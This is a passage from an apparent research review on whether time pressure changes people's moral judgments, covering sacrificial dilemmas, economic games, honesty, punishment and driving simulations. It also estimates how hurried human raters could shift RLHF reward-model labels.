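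Poor comprehension can't easily explain the results either. Confused people would answer more randomly, which should push every share towards 50%. Under time pressure, the share of utilitarian answers did move closer to 50% in the footbridge dilemma, from 15% to 25%, but it moved further away in the switch dilemma, from 59% to 66%.

In Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, 119 female Japanese students heard and saw the switch dilemma, then had 5 seconds to mark an answer. They next filled in a questionnaire, answered again with no time limit, talked in groups of three or four for about five minutes, and answered a third time. Utilitarian answers fell from 52.9% (63 people) to 43.7% (52) after deliberation and 37.0% (44) after discussion.

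These students therefore became less utilitarian after deliberating, the reverse of what Greene's model predicts. But between the first two answers, they filled in a questionnaire asking whether they agreed with statements such as "I do not want to be responsible for victimizing one person." Reading that may have changed some minds by itself. Everyone also answered in the same order, so the experiment can't separate the effect of time from the effect of being asked again.

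Hashimoto and colleagues think many of the students wanted to avoid responsibility. Students who scored higher on the questions about responsibility were less willing to pull the lever, while agreement with deontological statements had no consistent effect. If that is why they refused, calling their refusals deontological is misleading.

Del Popolo Cristaldi, Palmiotti and colleagues (2024), in *Pulling the lever in a hurry*, let people read each story at their own pace and then gave one group 8 seconds to read the proposed action and decide. On switch-type dilemmas, the hurried group took 5.7 seconds on average and the other group took 10.4. The two groups' choices were almost identical, though with only 53 people the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

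| Experiment | Dilemma | Time limit | Utilitarian answers, hurried | Utilitarian answers, unhurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinghög and colleagues | Switch | 35 s | 66% | 59% |
| | Footbridge | 35 s | 25% | 15% |
| | Fumes (diverting gas from three patients to one) | 35 s | 59% | 55% |
| | Lifeboat (throwing an injured person overboard) | 35 s | 46% | 51% |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Switch | 5 s | 53% | 44% |
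| Del Popolo Cristaldi and colleagues | Switch type | 8 s | 71% | 68% |
| | Footbridge type | 8 s | 22% | 22% |

Greene's model predicts lower figures in the hurried column, but only the lifeboat dilemma fits.

Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo (2020) used even shorter deadlines in *Extreme time-pressure reveals utilitarian intuitions in sacrificial dilemmas*. In four studies with 2,264 people, they told some to think fast and gave them very little time, and told others to think carefully and made them wait. They concluded that people have utilitarian intuitions about these dilemmas. If people give utilitarian answers even when they have almost no time to reason, those answers can't all come from slow reasoning.

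### What people do with a second chance

Bago and De Neys (2019) used the two-response design to look for such intuitions directly. In one study, 101 people gave their first answers under a deadline while remembering a pattern of dots, and could then think and answer again.

Across the experiments that Quinlan and Cohen summarise, about 74% of the pairs of answers were utilitarian both times, and 10% were deontological both times. In 11%, the answer changed from deontological to utilitarian, which is the correction that Greene's model describes. In about 5%, it changed the other way. Among the pairs that ended with a utilitarian answer, about seven in eight had also started with one.

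These results partly support both sides. Reflection raised the share of utilitarian answers from about 79% to 85%, as Greene would predict. But he attributes most utilitarian judgments to slow reasoning, and here most of them came before reflection.

Bago and De Neys favour a *hybrid model*, in which people quickly form both deontological and utilitarian intuitions. The stronger intuition determines the first answer, and when the two are close in strength, people notice a conflict and may think further. Gürçay and Baron also hold that both responses are available from the start and compete, with the outcome depending on the person and the dilemma. On these accounts, time pressure does not consistently favour either response. It can make an answer less settled without making it more deontological, which could explain why the results in the table vary so much.

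### Two meta-analyses

Rehren combined 109 effect sizes from 68 studies with 14,003 participants. The studies tested the effects of cognitive load, fatigue or stress, instructions, and time limits or delays. Rehren measured each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between the groups in standard deviations, with positive values for results that fit Greene's model. The pooled effect was 0.06 (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12), which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

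*Intuitive deontology?* (Fahrenwaldt, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) combined 731 effects from 139 studies and found a highly significant odds ratio of 1.18, with an interval from 1.10 to 1.26. This means that people relying on intuition give 18% more deontological answers for every utilitarian one. Rahal (2025), a co-author, introduced the paper online with the words "It's complicated".

The two results look contradictory, but a standard approximation puts them on the same scale:

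$$g \approx \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi}\,\ln(\text{odds ratio})$$

An odds ratio of 1.18 is equivalent to a *g* of 0.09, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.13. Rehren's estimate was 0.06, and each estimate is inside the other's interval. The analyses roughly agree on the size of the effect, and the larger one's estimate is precise enough to rule out zero. They also differ in scope, because Rehren counted only judgments about what someone should do, not participants' answers about what they would do. The two analyses drew on the same literature, so the second isn't an independent confirmation of the first.

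Single experiments have been far too small to settle whether time pressure affects judgments about moral dilemmas. An experiment with two equal groups would need about 3,900 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, and none of Rehren's 68 studies had that many. The experiment by Tinghög and colleagues could reliably detect only effects of 0.17 or more, so its result is as consistent with a small effect as with no effect.

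Publication bias is a more serious problem, because pooling more studies doesn't remove it. Rehren found very few small published studies with results against the model, which suggests that some went unpublished. One correction, which fills in the studies that seem to be missing, lowered the estimate to −0.02. Another gave −0.11, which would mean that time pressure makes people more utilitarian, though this method tends to overcorrect. The peer-reviewed studies averaged 0.08, and the few unpublished ones averaged −0.05.

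Rehren also looked for conditions under which the effect was larger.

- Personal dilemmas, where Greene expects the strongest effect, gave only 0.03. The most divisive of them gave 0.05.
- Studies that combined several methods of hurrying people should have had the strongest effect, but they averaged −0.09. More than three quarters of the people in this group come from the four studies by Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo and a study of 2,686 people by Schwitzgebel and Cushman.
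- Students averaged 0.15, and so did Europeans. No version of the theory predicts either result.
- Studies with a successful check on their method averaged 0.11, which is significant. This is the best evidence for Greene in the analysis, though these studies didn't differ reliably from the others.
- Fatigue and stress had a larger effect than load or instructions, although it wasn't significant by itself.

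So part of the human effect may come from stress, which a network doesn't share.

Most of the variation, 81%, was between different results from the same study, and only 2% was between studies. So the conflicting results don't come mainly from differences between laboratories. The same experimenters, often with the same participants, get different results from one measure to the next, as Tinghög and colleagues did with the footbridge and lifeboat dilemmas.

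### Thinking about reasons

All these studies classify each answer as utilitarian or deontological, but someone may refuse to push the stranger for several reasons. She may think killing is wrong, she may doubt that the benefit is worth it, or she may prefer not to get involved. The CNI model separates these with three numbers. *C* is sensitivity to consequences, *N* is sensitivity to moral norms, and *I* is a general preference for inaction. In an ordinary sacrificial dilemma, the probability that someone accepts the harm is

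$$P(\text{accept}) = C + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$$

The person chooses based on the consequences with probability *C*. Otherwise, she follows the norm against harm with probability *N*. If neither determines her choice, she does nothing with probability *I* and acts with probability 1 − *I*. Researchers can't estimate all three numbers from one dilemma, so they write each story in four versions, which vary in whether acting does more good than harm and whether a norm forbids or requires action.

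Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One’s Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, used this model to compare people who followed their gut reactions with people who thought about reasons for their answers and expected to explain them later. In three experiments with 917 people in total, thinking about reasons raised *N* from 0.40 to 0.49, from 0.56 to 0.62, and from 0.61 to 0.67. It had no consistent effect on *C* or *I*. In the third experiment, the formula gives

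$$0.27 + 0.73 \times 0.39 \times 0.45 \approx 0.40$$

for people who followed their gut, and

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.33 \times 0.41 \approx 0.35$$

for people who thought about reasons. Reflection therefore made people slightly less willing to accept the harm, though on ordinary dilemmas alone the difference wasn't quite significant.

The groups took about the same time, once Ng and colleagues removed a few very slow participants from the first experiment. A third group in the last experiment thought about their intuitions instead of reasons, and their *N* stayed at 0.59. This suggests that what people thought about affected their judgments, even when they spent no more time thinking. A developer who asks raters to justify each label might get more rule-following labels without giving them more time.

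Time pressure has given inconsistent results in studies using the CNI model. Kroneisen and Steghaus (2021) found that it lowered sensitivity to consequences but not to norms, as Greene's dual-process theory predicts. The effect did not reappear when they told people to deliberate or to answer quickly instead of setting time limits. In two studies by Gawronski and colleagues (2017), cognitive load only made people more inclined to do nothing.

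### Do the answers reveal the reasoning?

Quinlan and Cohen argue that the method rests on the untested assumptions that people use only utilitarian or deontological reasoning, that each kind always leads to the same choice, and that people never make mistakes in applying it. If half the participants flip the switch, researchers usually conclude that half reasoned in each way. But the participants could all have guessed, or all have attempted the same calculation and got it wrong half the time. Quinlan and Cohen think the CNI model inherits these assumptions because it also matches each choice to a kind of reasoning in advance.

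They also report that five professional philosophers examined one widely used set of dilemmas and judged that fewer than half involved a choice between utilitarian and deontological options.

This criticism is a strong objection to Greene's explanation, and it fits Hashimoto's students, who seem to have refused for a reason outside both categories. Quinlan and Cohen also call the theory unfalsifiable, which is harder to accept because Greene's model predicted that haste would reduce utilitarian answers, especially in personal dilemmas, and Rehren's analysis shows that this prediction can fail. Researchers can also measure whether time pressure changes people's choices without classifying the reasoning behind them.

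Newer methods try to measure the reasoning separately. *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2026) uses separate questions to ask people how far they relied on rules, on costs and benefits, on intuition and on deliberation. It can therefore record that someone followed a rule after long thought, or saw at once that saving five people was better than saving one. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer have revised the CNI model to use views that participants express while arguing about the cases.

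Imagined dilemmas may also be a poor guide to real choices. Bostyn and colleagues (2018) showed people a cage with five mice and another with one, both apparently wired to a shock machine. After 20 seconds the five would get a painful shock, unless the participant pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. Only 16% let the five be shocked, compared with 34% who said they would after reading a description of the same situation. This 18-point difference is larger than the effect of any time limit in the table above.

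### Helping friends and strangers

In *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, Zhang and Huang (2026) tested moral choices that are more common in everyday life than choices about killing. In each of 30 situations, someone needs help while the participant is busy with an important task. The 150 participants, all Chinese students, read each situation at their own pace and then chose whether to help. They chose to help in 34% of cases with unlimited time to decide, 62% with 3 seconds, and 69% with 1.9 seconds.

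A second experiment, with 120 students, varied *self-relevance*, or how close the person in trouble was to the participant.

| Person in need | No limit | 3 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 91% | 96% | 98% |
| Acquaintance | 62% | 68% | 75% |
| Stranger | 19% | 28% | 35% |

Time pressure increased helping in every row of the table. Zhang and Huang suggest that choices about friends are less sensitive to time pressure, but the rate of helping friends had little room to rise above 91%. Measured by odds, the tightest time limit affected choices about friends most, multiplying the odds of helping by about 5, compared with 2.3 for strangers.

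These effects are far larger than any in the sacrificial dilemmas, and there are two reasons to doubt their size. The same key meant "help" throughout, so participants who pressed it out of habit when hurried would have looked generous. The statistics for the first experiment are also inconsistent. The reported F value implies that time pressure explains 70% of the variation between people, but the paper gives 34%. Still, the design involves self-interest, which the trolley cases leave out. A rater judging whether someone else should stop to help has nothing to lose and no friend in trouble. If haste mainly stops people from weighing their own interests, it may have little effect on her labels.

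### How many labels would change

The pooled effects allow a rough estimate of how much hurrying raters would matter. If a share *p* of unhurried labels is deontological, an odds ratio of 1.18 turns it into

$$p' = \frac{1.18\,p}{1 - p + 1.18\,p}$$

When raters are evenly split, the deontological share rises from 50% to 54%, a net change of about 4 labels in 100 (confidence interval 2 to 6). The change is smaller when raters mostly agree. For example, a share of 10% rises to 11.6%. Rehren's estimate gives a net change of about 3 labels in 100 for an even split (interval 0 to 5), but the corrections for publication bias reverse the direction, giving a shift of 1 to 5 labels away from deontological judgments.

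These figures understate how many individual labels would change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the two-response experiments, about 16% of answers changed, but the net shift was 6 points. Some of those answers would probably have changed when people were asked again, regardless of how much time they had.

A Bradley–Terry reward model treats the difference between two rewards as the log odds that raters prefer one answer to the other, so multiplying those odds by 1.18 changes the difference by ln 1.18, or about 0.17 points. A policy that always picks the higher-scoring answer would change its choice only where 46 to 50% of unhurried raters favored the deontological side.

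These are averages over trolley problems and similar dilemmas, and few of the items labelled for an AI assistant resemble those. The shift could be larger for a particular kind of case, as it was for the footbridge dilemma, where time pressure raised the share of utilitarian answers by 10 percentage points. A developer can measure the shift for a given kind of item by having one group of raters judge it with a deadline and another group without. Detecting a shift from 50% to 54% would take about 2,400 independent labels in each group.

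## Experiments on cooperation, honesty, punishment and driving under time pressure

People gain and lose nothing by answering a trolley problem. But many choices that people want an AI to handle well, such as whether to share, tell the truth or penalise a cheat, require the chooser to give something up. Researchers have tested whether haste changes these choices by having people play for real money under time limits. They have also put people in simulated cars, where nobody can get hurt but they must choose within a few seconds at most.

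### Sharing money in a hurry

The usual test of cooperation is the *public goods game*. Suppose four strangers each receive $4 and decide privately how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and splits equally. If everyone puts in everything, each player ends up with $8. But a player gets back only 50 cents for each dollar she puts in, so she earns more by keeping her money, whatever the others do. She ends up with $10 if she keeps her $4 while the others put in all of theirs, and with $2 if she puts in all of hers while the others put in nothing.

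*Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) reports ten studies with economic games. Greene also proposed the dual-process model of the trolley cases. People who decided faster gave more, and people who had to decide quickly gave more than people who had to wait. The Harvard Gazette, in *Rapid acts of kindness* (2012), took the result to mean that generosity comes spontaneously and that reflection makes people more selfish. The proposed explanation, the *social heuristics hypothesis*, is that quick choices follow habits from everyday life, where people meet again and can punish a cheat, so cooperation usually benefits them. With time to think, people notice that an anonymous one-off game is different. If that were right, a developer who wanted a generous policy might do better to train it on hurried choices.

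Bouwmeester and colleagues at 21 laboratories repeated one of the ten studies and registered their plans in advance. One group had to decide within 10 seconds, and the other had to wait at least that long. According to the *Registered Replication Report* (2017), the hurried group gave 0.37 percentage points less of their money than the other group. In the same comparison using the original data, the hurried group gave 8.6 points more.

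### How a deadline can select people

In the replication, 65.9% of the hurried group missed the deadline, and 7.5% of the waiting group answered too early. When the laboratories excluded these people, as the original analysis had, the hurried group gave 10.37 points more than the waiting group, about two thirds of the 15.31-point difference in the original study.

Excluding people can create an effect like this even if time pressure does nothing. Suppose 34% of people are quick and give 65% of their money, and the other 66% are slow and give 50%, with or without a deadline. Random assignment puts the same mixture in both groups. But only the quick people meet the deadline, and the few people in the waiting group who answer too early are also quick.

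| Who is counted | Hurried group gives | Waiting group gives | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 55% | 55% | 0 points |
| Only those who kept to the time limits | 65% | 54% | 11 points |

So a 15-point difference between two kinds of people is enough to produce the 10-point difference in the replication. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* had already warned in 2014 that leaving out people who ignored the time limit can impair causal inference.

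Counting everyone also has a drawback, because it mixes people whom the deadline hurried with people who ignored it. A standard correction accounts for this without excluding anyone. About 34% of the hurried group decided within 10 seconds, compared with 7.5% of the waiting group, so the instructions led about 27% of people to decide within 10 seconds when they otherwise would have taken longer. If the instructions changed only those people's choices, the effect on them was −0.37 ÷ 0.27, or about −1.4 points. That estimate is nearly four times as uncertain as the original −0.37, but it doesn't suggest a large increase in generosity.

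A developer who sets a time limit for raters faces the same problem. If she discards late labels, the remaining ones over-represent quick raters and easy items, and either bias can change what the reward model learns.

### Does any effect on cooperation remain?

Rand has argued that many experiments found no effect because too few participants kept to the time limits. In *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018), Isler, Maule and Starmer designed their experiment to fix this and found more cooperation under time pressure. They believed this was the first such result from a group unconnected to Rand's. By their account, 12 earlier independent studies had found no positive effect.

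A 2020 meta-analysis pooled 82 experiments with 29,315 participants. Some experiments used time limits, and others used cognitive load, fatigue or instructions to rely on intuition. Together, these methods raised contributions by 2.2 percentage points, which was statistically significant. But this result depended on six experiments that told people to rely on emotion over reason, which participants may have taken as a request to be nice. Without those six, the effect was 1 point and no longer significant (p = 0.076). Time limits alone raised contributions by about 0.6 points. Experiments with higher compliance didn't show clearly larger effects, which counts against Rand's explanation.

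If contributions vary with a standard deviation of 40 points, a single experiment would need about 50,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 1 point. Such an effect equals a *g* of 0.025, well below the pooled estimates of 0.06 and 0.09 for the sacrificial dilemmas.

Results for simple giving are similar. In *Altruism, fast and slow?* (2018), Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens pooled 22 experiments with more than 12,000 people, most of whom could gain nothing by being generous, and found an overall effect very close to zero. This is another reason to doubt the size of Zhang and Huang's result, in which the tightest deadline doubled the rate of helping. The two findings don't contradict each other directly, because Zhang and Huang's participants gave up imagined time rather than money.

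Practice may also affect quick choices. In *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* (2014), Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester failed to reproduce the cooperation effect and pointed out that it had also faded in Rand's own studies of workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. By April 2013, the median American worker in a survey there had taken part in 10 public goods games. If quick choices follow habit, these workers may have picked up new habits from the games. Likewise, a professional rater who has compared thousands of answers may have quick reactions that come from the job and its guidelines, which would make her a poor stand-in for a hurried member of the public.

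### Honesty

Experiments on lying have produced conflicting evidence about whether time pressure makes people more or less honest. In a *deception game*, one player knows something that another doesn't and can earn more by misleading her. Capraro (2017) found that time pressure made people more honest in such games, and a further experiment by Capraro, Schulz and Rand (2019) supported this finding. Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012) had concluded that honesty requires time. Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024), in *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, also count a 2019 meta-analysis by Köbis and colleagues as evidence that people lie more when they have less capacity to think.

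Part of the conflict may come from differences in whom the lie harms, which in a deception game is the other player. In the experiments by Shalvi and colleagues, people reported a die roll that only they could see, and a false report cost only the experimenter money. Time pressure might make people more willing to cheat an institution without making them more willing to cheat another person. The paper's title, *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, also suggests that time to think helps less when people can find an excuse.

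All these experiments measure whether people lie when it pays them. A hurried rater judging whether a chatbot's answer is misleading is more likely to lack the time to notice that the answer is false than to lie about it.

### Punishment

Research on punishment has mostly used the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so rejecting an unfair offer means giving up money to punish the proposer. Philippsen and colleagues cite eight papers in which people rejected more offers when they had less capacity to think, or fewer after a delay. They also cite six that did not reproduce such results and three that found the reverse.

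Philippsen and colleagues used a different game, in which cooperating and punishing are separate decisions. Each participant met 20 partners in turn. If both cooperated, each gained 10 cents, and if both defected, neither gained anything. If only one defected, the defector gained 20 cents and the cooperator lost 10. The participant could then pay up to 5 cents to punish her partner, who lost 10 cents for each cent she paid. The partners were computer programs, and half of them defected, but participants learned this only afterwards.

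A participant who cooperated may punish a defector because he defected, which Philippsen and colleagues call *moral punishment*, or because she tends to punish anyone. Their model separates the two:

$$P(\text{punish}) = P_{\text{moral}} + (1 - P_{\text{moral}})\,b$$

Here *b* is the tendency to punish regardless of what happened, which the model estimates from cases where both players cooperated. Separating *b* from *P*ₘₒᵣₐₗ matters because they can move in opposite directions. If *P*ₘₒᵣₐₗ fell from 0.60 to 0.55 while *b* rose from 0.05 to 0.10, the rate of punishing defectors would only fall from 62% to about 60%, even though punishment became noticeably less selective.

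In the first experiment, half of the 206 participants had 5 seconds for each decision, and the other half had as long as they liked. Time pressure lowered moral punishment, raised *b*, and made people who had defected more likely to punish partners who had cooperated. It had no significant effect on cooperation. The limit was mild, since people without one took only 3.5 seconds to decide on a punishment, compared with 2.4 seconds under pressure. Those who ran out of time repeated the round, so slow participants stayed in the experiment.

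In the second experiment, 508 people either decided on punishments at their own pace, which took about 3 seconds, or had to think for 30 seconds first. The wait increased moral punishment. It also made people who had defected more likely to punish other defectors, and it slightly lowered cooperation, even though nobody had to wait before deciding whether to cooperate. The wait had no detectable effect on *b*, so its effects weren't simply the opposite of those of time pressure.

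In the third experiment, all 527 participants had to wait, but some were told to think about whether punishing would be profitable and others about whether their partner had been fair. Thinking about profit lowered moral punishment and cooperation, and raised *b* and the punishment of cooperators. This fits what Ng and colleagues found when they asked people to think about reasons for their answers to moral dilemmas.

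The effects were small. In the first experiment, the effect on moral punishment was 0.06 on a scale where 0.1 conventionally counts as small. The analysis also pooled 20 decisions from each person, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are, and Philippsen and colleagues did not preregister the study. In its favour, three of the four researchers had found a similar pattern in 2021 using cognitive load instead of a deadline, but independent laboratories have yet to confirm the finding.

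### Driving with one second to choose

The deadlines in these games are still long compared with those for a car. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a suburban road. An obstacle appeared out of the fog in each lane, and the driver had to choose which to hit. The obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups, and sometimes one lane was empty. Each person drove nine trials with 4 seconds to choose and nine with 1 second. The car couldn't brake, so every trial ended in one lane or the other. Nobody could fail to answer, which avoids the selection problem in the cooperation experiments.

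Sütfeld and colleagues gave each obstacle a single number, its *value of life*, and fitted these numbers to the choices. Leaving out small terms for the choice of lane, the model is

$$P(\text{spare } i \text{ rather than } j) = \sigma(v_i - v_j)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use, so the experiment amounts to fitting one small reward model to hurried choices and another to less hurried ones. With 4 seconds to choose, for example, a boy had a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12, which gives the boy a 65% chance of being spared over the man.

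A model that gave each obstacle a single value predicted new choices slightly better than a more flexible model with a separate parameter for each of the 153 pairs, even though the flexible model could represent circular preferences, such as goat over boar, boar over deer and deer over goat. A simpler model with only five categories (empty lane, objects, animals, people, and groups) did about as well as the model with individual values.

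| | 4 seconds | 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the only obstacle when the other lane was empty | 2.8% | 12.0% |
| Choices the value-of-life model predicted correctly | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| Range of fitted values, relative to 4 seconds | 100% | 50% |

Hitting an obstacle when an empty lane is available is almost certainly a slip. Sütfeld and colleagues couldn't tell whether slips explained all the other changes, but they seem to explain most of them, since slips rose by 9 percentage points and the model's accuracy fell by 11. Slips also limit how large a gap between values the data can show. If drivers pick the wrong lane 2.8% of the time even when the choice is obvious, the largest possible gap is ln(0.972/0.028), or about 3.5. With 12% slips, it is about 2.0.

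These accuracy figures are slightly inflated because, before fitting the final models, Sütfeld and colleagues removed three people who had chosen against the model's predictions in more than half of their trials.

With 4 seconds, drivers also tended to stay in their lane when the obstacles had similar values, but with 1 second they didn't. If staying put counts as deontological, this goes against Greene's model. But *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) found evidence that time pressure doesn't affect this tendency. Its 93 participants chose between pairs of people under limits of about 4 seconds or 1.2 to 1.6 seconds. The shorter limits weakened the preferences for sparing the young and against sparing the elderly by roughly a third, again as if people were making more mistakes.

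The 2019 paper also compared limits of about 4 seconds with unlimited time and found no systematic difference. People with unlimited time made 72 to 82% of their choices within those limits. So people seem to get most of the benefit of extra time somewhere between 1 and 4 seconds, at least for choices this simple. However, the people with a time limit wore headsets, while the others used a desktop screen. With 85 participants, the results on age were inconclusive.

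### Virtual and written dilemmas

Raters usually read about a situation that a car or a voice assistant would have to act in. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviewed 29 papers that bear on this difference and found a general trend towards utilitarian choices in virtual reality. The largest gaps between virtual reality and text come from the footbridge dilemma. In the second experiment of *Virtual Morality* (2016), 63% of people pushed the man off the bridge in a headset, but only 10% of those who read the story said they would. Both groups had 10 seconds to respond, so a difference in the time limit can't explain the gap. Another experiment in the review found a smaller gap, 43% to 31%.

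One explanation is that people in a headset see the victims, so the outcome weighs more heavily than the act of pushing. But choices didn't change when researchers made the harm from inaction more vivid. The gap is also much smaller in traffic dilemmas. Sütfeld and colleagues found in 2019 that written and virtual versions gave similar results, except that participants valued elderly people more highly in the realistic version.

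The review's other tests of time pressure show no consistent moral direction. In one experiment with 60 people, drivers with 5 seconds sacrificed themselves more often than drivers with 30 seconds. In another, 32 drivers had 2 seconds and poor visibility, and only 43% hit one pedestrian instead of five when they had that choice. But only 62.5% avoided the five even when the alternative was an empty lane. Many drivers evidently didn't manage to steer in time, so the 43% figure doesn't show that the rest refused to sacrifice one person. Pucci and Gagliardi also list the 2019 experiment by Sütfeld and colleagues as showing that time pressure reduced utilitarian choices, but its hurried trials offered a choice between hitting one person and hitting another, so drivers had no larger group to save.

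People may also decide differently in advance than at the wheel. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Luzuriaga and colleagues in which some people programmed a self-driving car and others drove a simulator. The programmers were more willing to endanger the car's occupants to save pedestrians. They had more time but were also further from the danger, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. It also doesn't show whether a car should copy either group.

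### Comparing the domains

Capraro (2024), in *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, looked for a common pattern in a meta-analysis of cooperation, altruism, truth telling, reciprocity and deontological judgment. He concluded that intuition favours self-preservation, and that people who rely on intuition avoid being harmed, dislike getting less than others, and avoid harming others, especially when doing so puts themselves at risk. This could explain why intuition does not make people kinder or more selfish in general, but the quality of the evidence varies greatly between domains.

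| Domain | Effect of haste | Size | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | No clear effect | About 0.6 points of contributions for time limits | Failed in 21 laboratories; one later independent success |
| Giving money | No clear effect | Close to zero | Pooled from 22 experiments |
| Honesty | More honesty in deception games, more lying in some other work | Varies in direction | Conflicting |
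| Punishment | Less moral and more indiscriminate | Very small (0.06 for moral punishment) | Similar result with cognitive load from largely the same team; ultimatum games conflict |
| Driving | Less consistent, with no reliable moral shift | Slips rose from 2.8% to 12.0% at 1 second | Follow-up by largely the same team also found weaker preferences |

The punishment and driving experiments suggest that haste makes people's choices less sensitive to the differences between options. The resulting random slips mostly leave the order of the options intact, and more labels can make up for them. At the drivers' slip rates, a developer would need about 1.5 times as many 1-second labels as 4-second labels to measure a close preference equally well. If haste instead shifts raters' values, making them more generous or harsher, collecting more hurried labels only makes the reward model more confident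 in the wrong answer.

More labels wouldn't restore the size of the differences, though, because a Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish slips from weak preferences and would still give values that are too close together. In the third step of RLHF, halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the policy would learn less from its raters. A developer can correct for this by including some comparisons with an obvious answer, as Sütfeld and colleagues did with the empty lane, and using them to estimate how often raters slip.

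## How long raters take and what their response times reveal

In the experiments above, hurried people had time limits ranging from about one second to 35 seconds, and some unhurried people had to wait half a minute before answering. To see which group paid raters resemble, we need to know how long they take. The published figures are incomplete, but they range from a few seconds to ten minutes. Many labels therefore involve less reflection than the phrase "slow human judgment" suggests.

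### Documented times per judgment

The best-known early RLHF project relied on very quick labels. For *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to compare clips of a simulated agent. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took an average of 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, much of which they must have spent watching. They received a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and a whole experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time.

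Comparing text took longer. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) estimates that raters took 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. They usually made three comparisons per passage, so the reading time averaged about 0.8 minutes per comparison. In *WebGPT* (2021), where a model researched its answers with a web browser, each comparison took about 10 minutes. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, the only indication is a screenshot of the raters' screen in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which shows a timer at 5 minutes 39 seconds. One screenshot doesn't give an average, and raters on that project scored every output separately before ranking them all.

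Recent projects vary almost as much. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) logged 2,100 judgments of chatbot answers for harmlessness and 2,100 for helpfulness, which averaged just under a minute each, excluding idle time. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), professional raters took 45 seconds to make a simple either-or choice, though there were only five of them. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), ranking two long answers to a deliberately hard question took 7 minutes.

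| Project | Year | What raters judged | Average time | Raters and pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* | 2017 (historical) | Two short clips | 3–5 seconds | Contractors |
| *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* | 2021 (historical) | Two summaries of a passage | 2.3 minutes, including a share of the reading | Hired labelers |
| *WebGPT* | 2021 (historical) | Two researched answers | 10 minutes | 56 contractors, paid by the hour |
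| *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* | 2025 | Two answers | 45 seconds | 5 professionals with two hours of training |
| *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* | 2025 | Two long answers to a hard question | 7 minutes | Paid annotators |
| *PERSONAJUDGE* | 2026 | Chatbot answers | 56–57 seconds | 21 people, 100 items each per dataset |

The median judgment in *PERSONAJUDGE* took 47 or 48 seconds, long enough to read about 190 words at an ordinary pace. If a conversation and its answers run much longer, the rater has to skim or decide before reaching the end.

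Users who compare two ChatGPT answers in the middle of their own work are unpaid and may put in even less effort. The method in *Users as Annotators* (2025) therefore estimates how attentive each user was and uses the estimates to decide which labels to keep.

Hourly pay gives raters less reason to rush than pay per label would. The raters for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) earned an hourly wage however many comparisons of short summaries they finished. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in five countries gave preferences at hourly rates of $28 to $90, depending on their country and education. They were told to give their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. But slow labels are expensive for the developer. At the 2025 study's rates, a 57-second judgment costs $0.44 to $1.43, and a ten-minute one costs $4.67 to $15.

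It's hard to tell from these records whether extra time makes raters agree more. Raters for *WebGPT* spent ten minutes on each comparison and agreed with each other 73% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, raters agreed with each other 72% of the time in the training data, and the researchers, who presumably took care, agreed among themselves 73% of the time. The tasks were different, so this doesn't show that extra time is useless, but careful people evidently still disagree a good deal.

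### The drift-diffusion model

Even where a developer has logged how long each label took, it isn't obvious what a long time means. The standard account of response times in psychology is the drift-diffusion model. In its simplest form, it describes a choice between answers *A* and *B* as follows.

1. The rater reads both answers. A running total of evidence starts at zero.
2. The total drifts towards the answer she prefers, at a rate *r* that is larger the stronger her preference. Random noise pushes it up and down along the way.
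3. When the total reaches +*a*, she picks *A*. If it reaches −*a* first, she picks *B*.

The threshold *a* represents her caution, or how much evidence she wants before she commits herself. With noise of a standard size, the chance of choosing *A* and the average decision time *T* are

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2ar}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a \tanh(ar)}{r}$$

and for an exact tie, where *r* is zero, the average time is *a*². The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a reward difference of 2*ar*. A reward model fitted to choices alone therefore learns caution and strength of preference multiplied together.

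Suppose we measure time in seconds and compare a rater whose threshold is 3 with one whose threshold is 1.5, perhaps because she is in a hurry.

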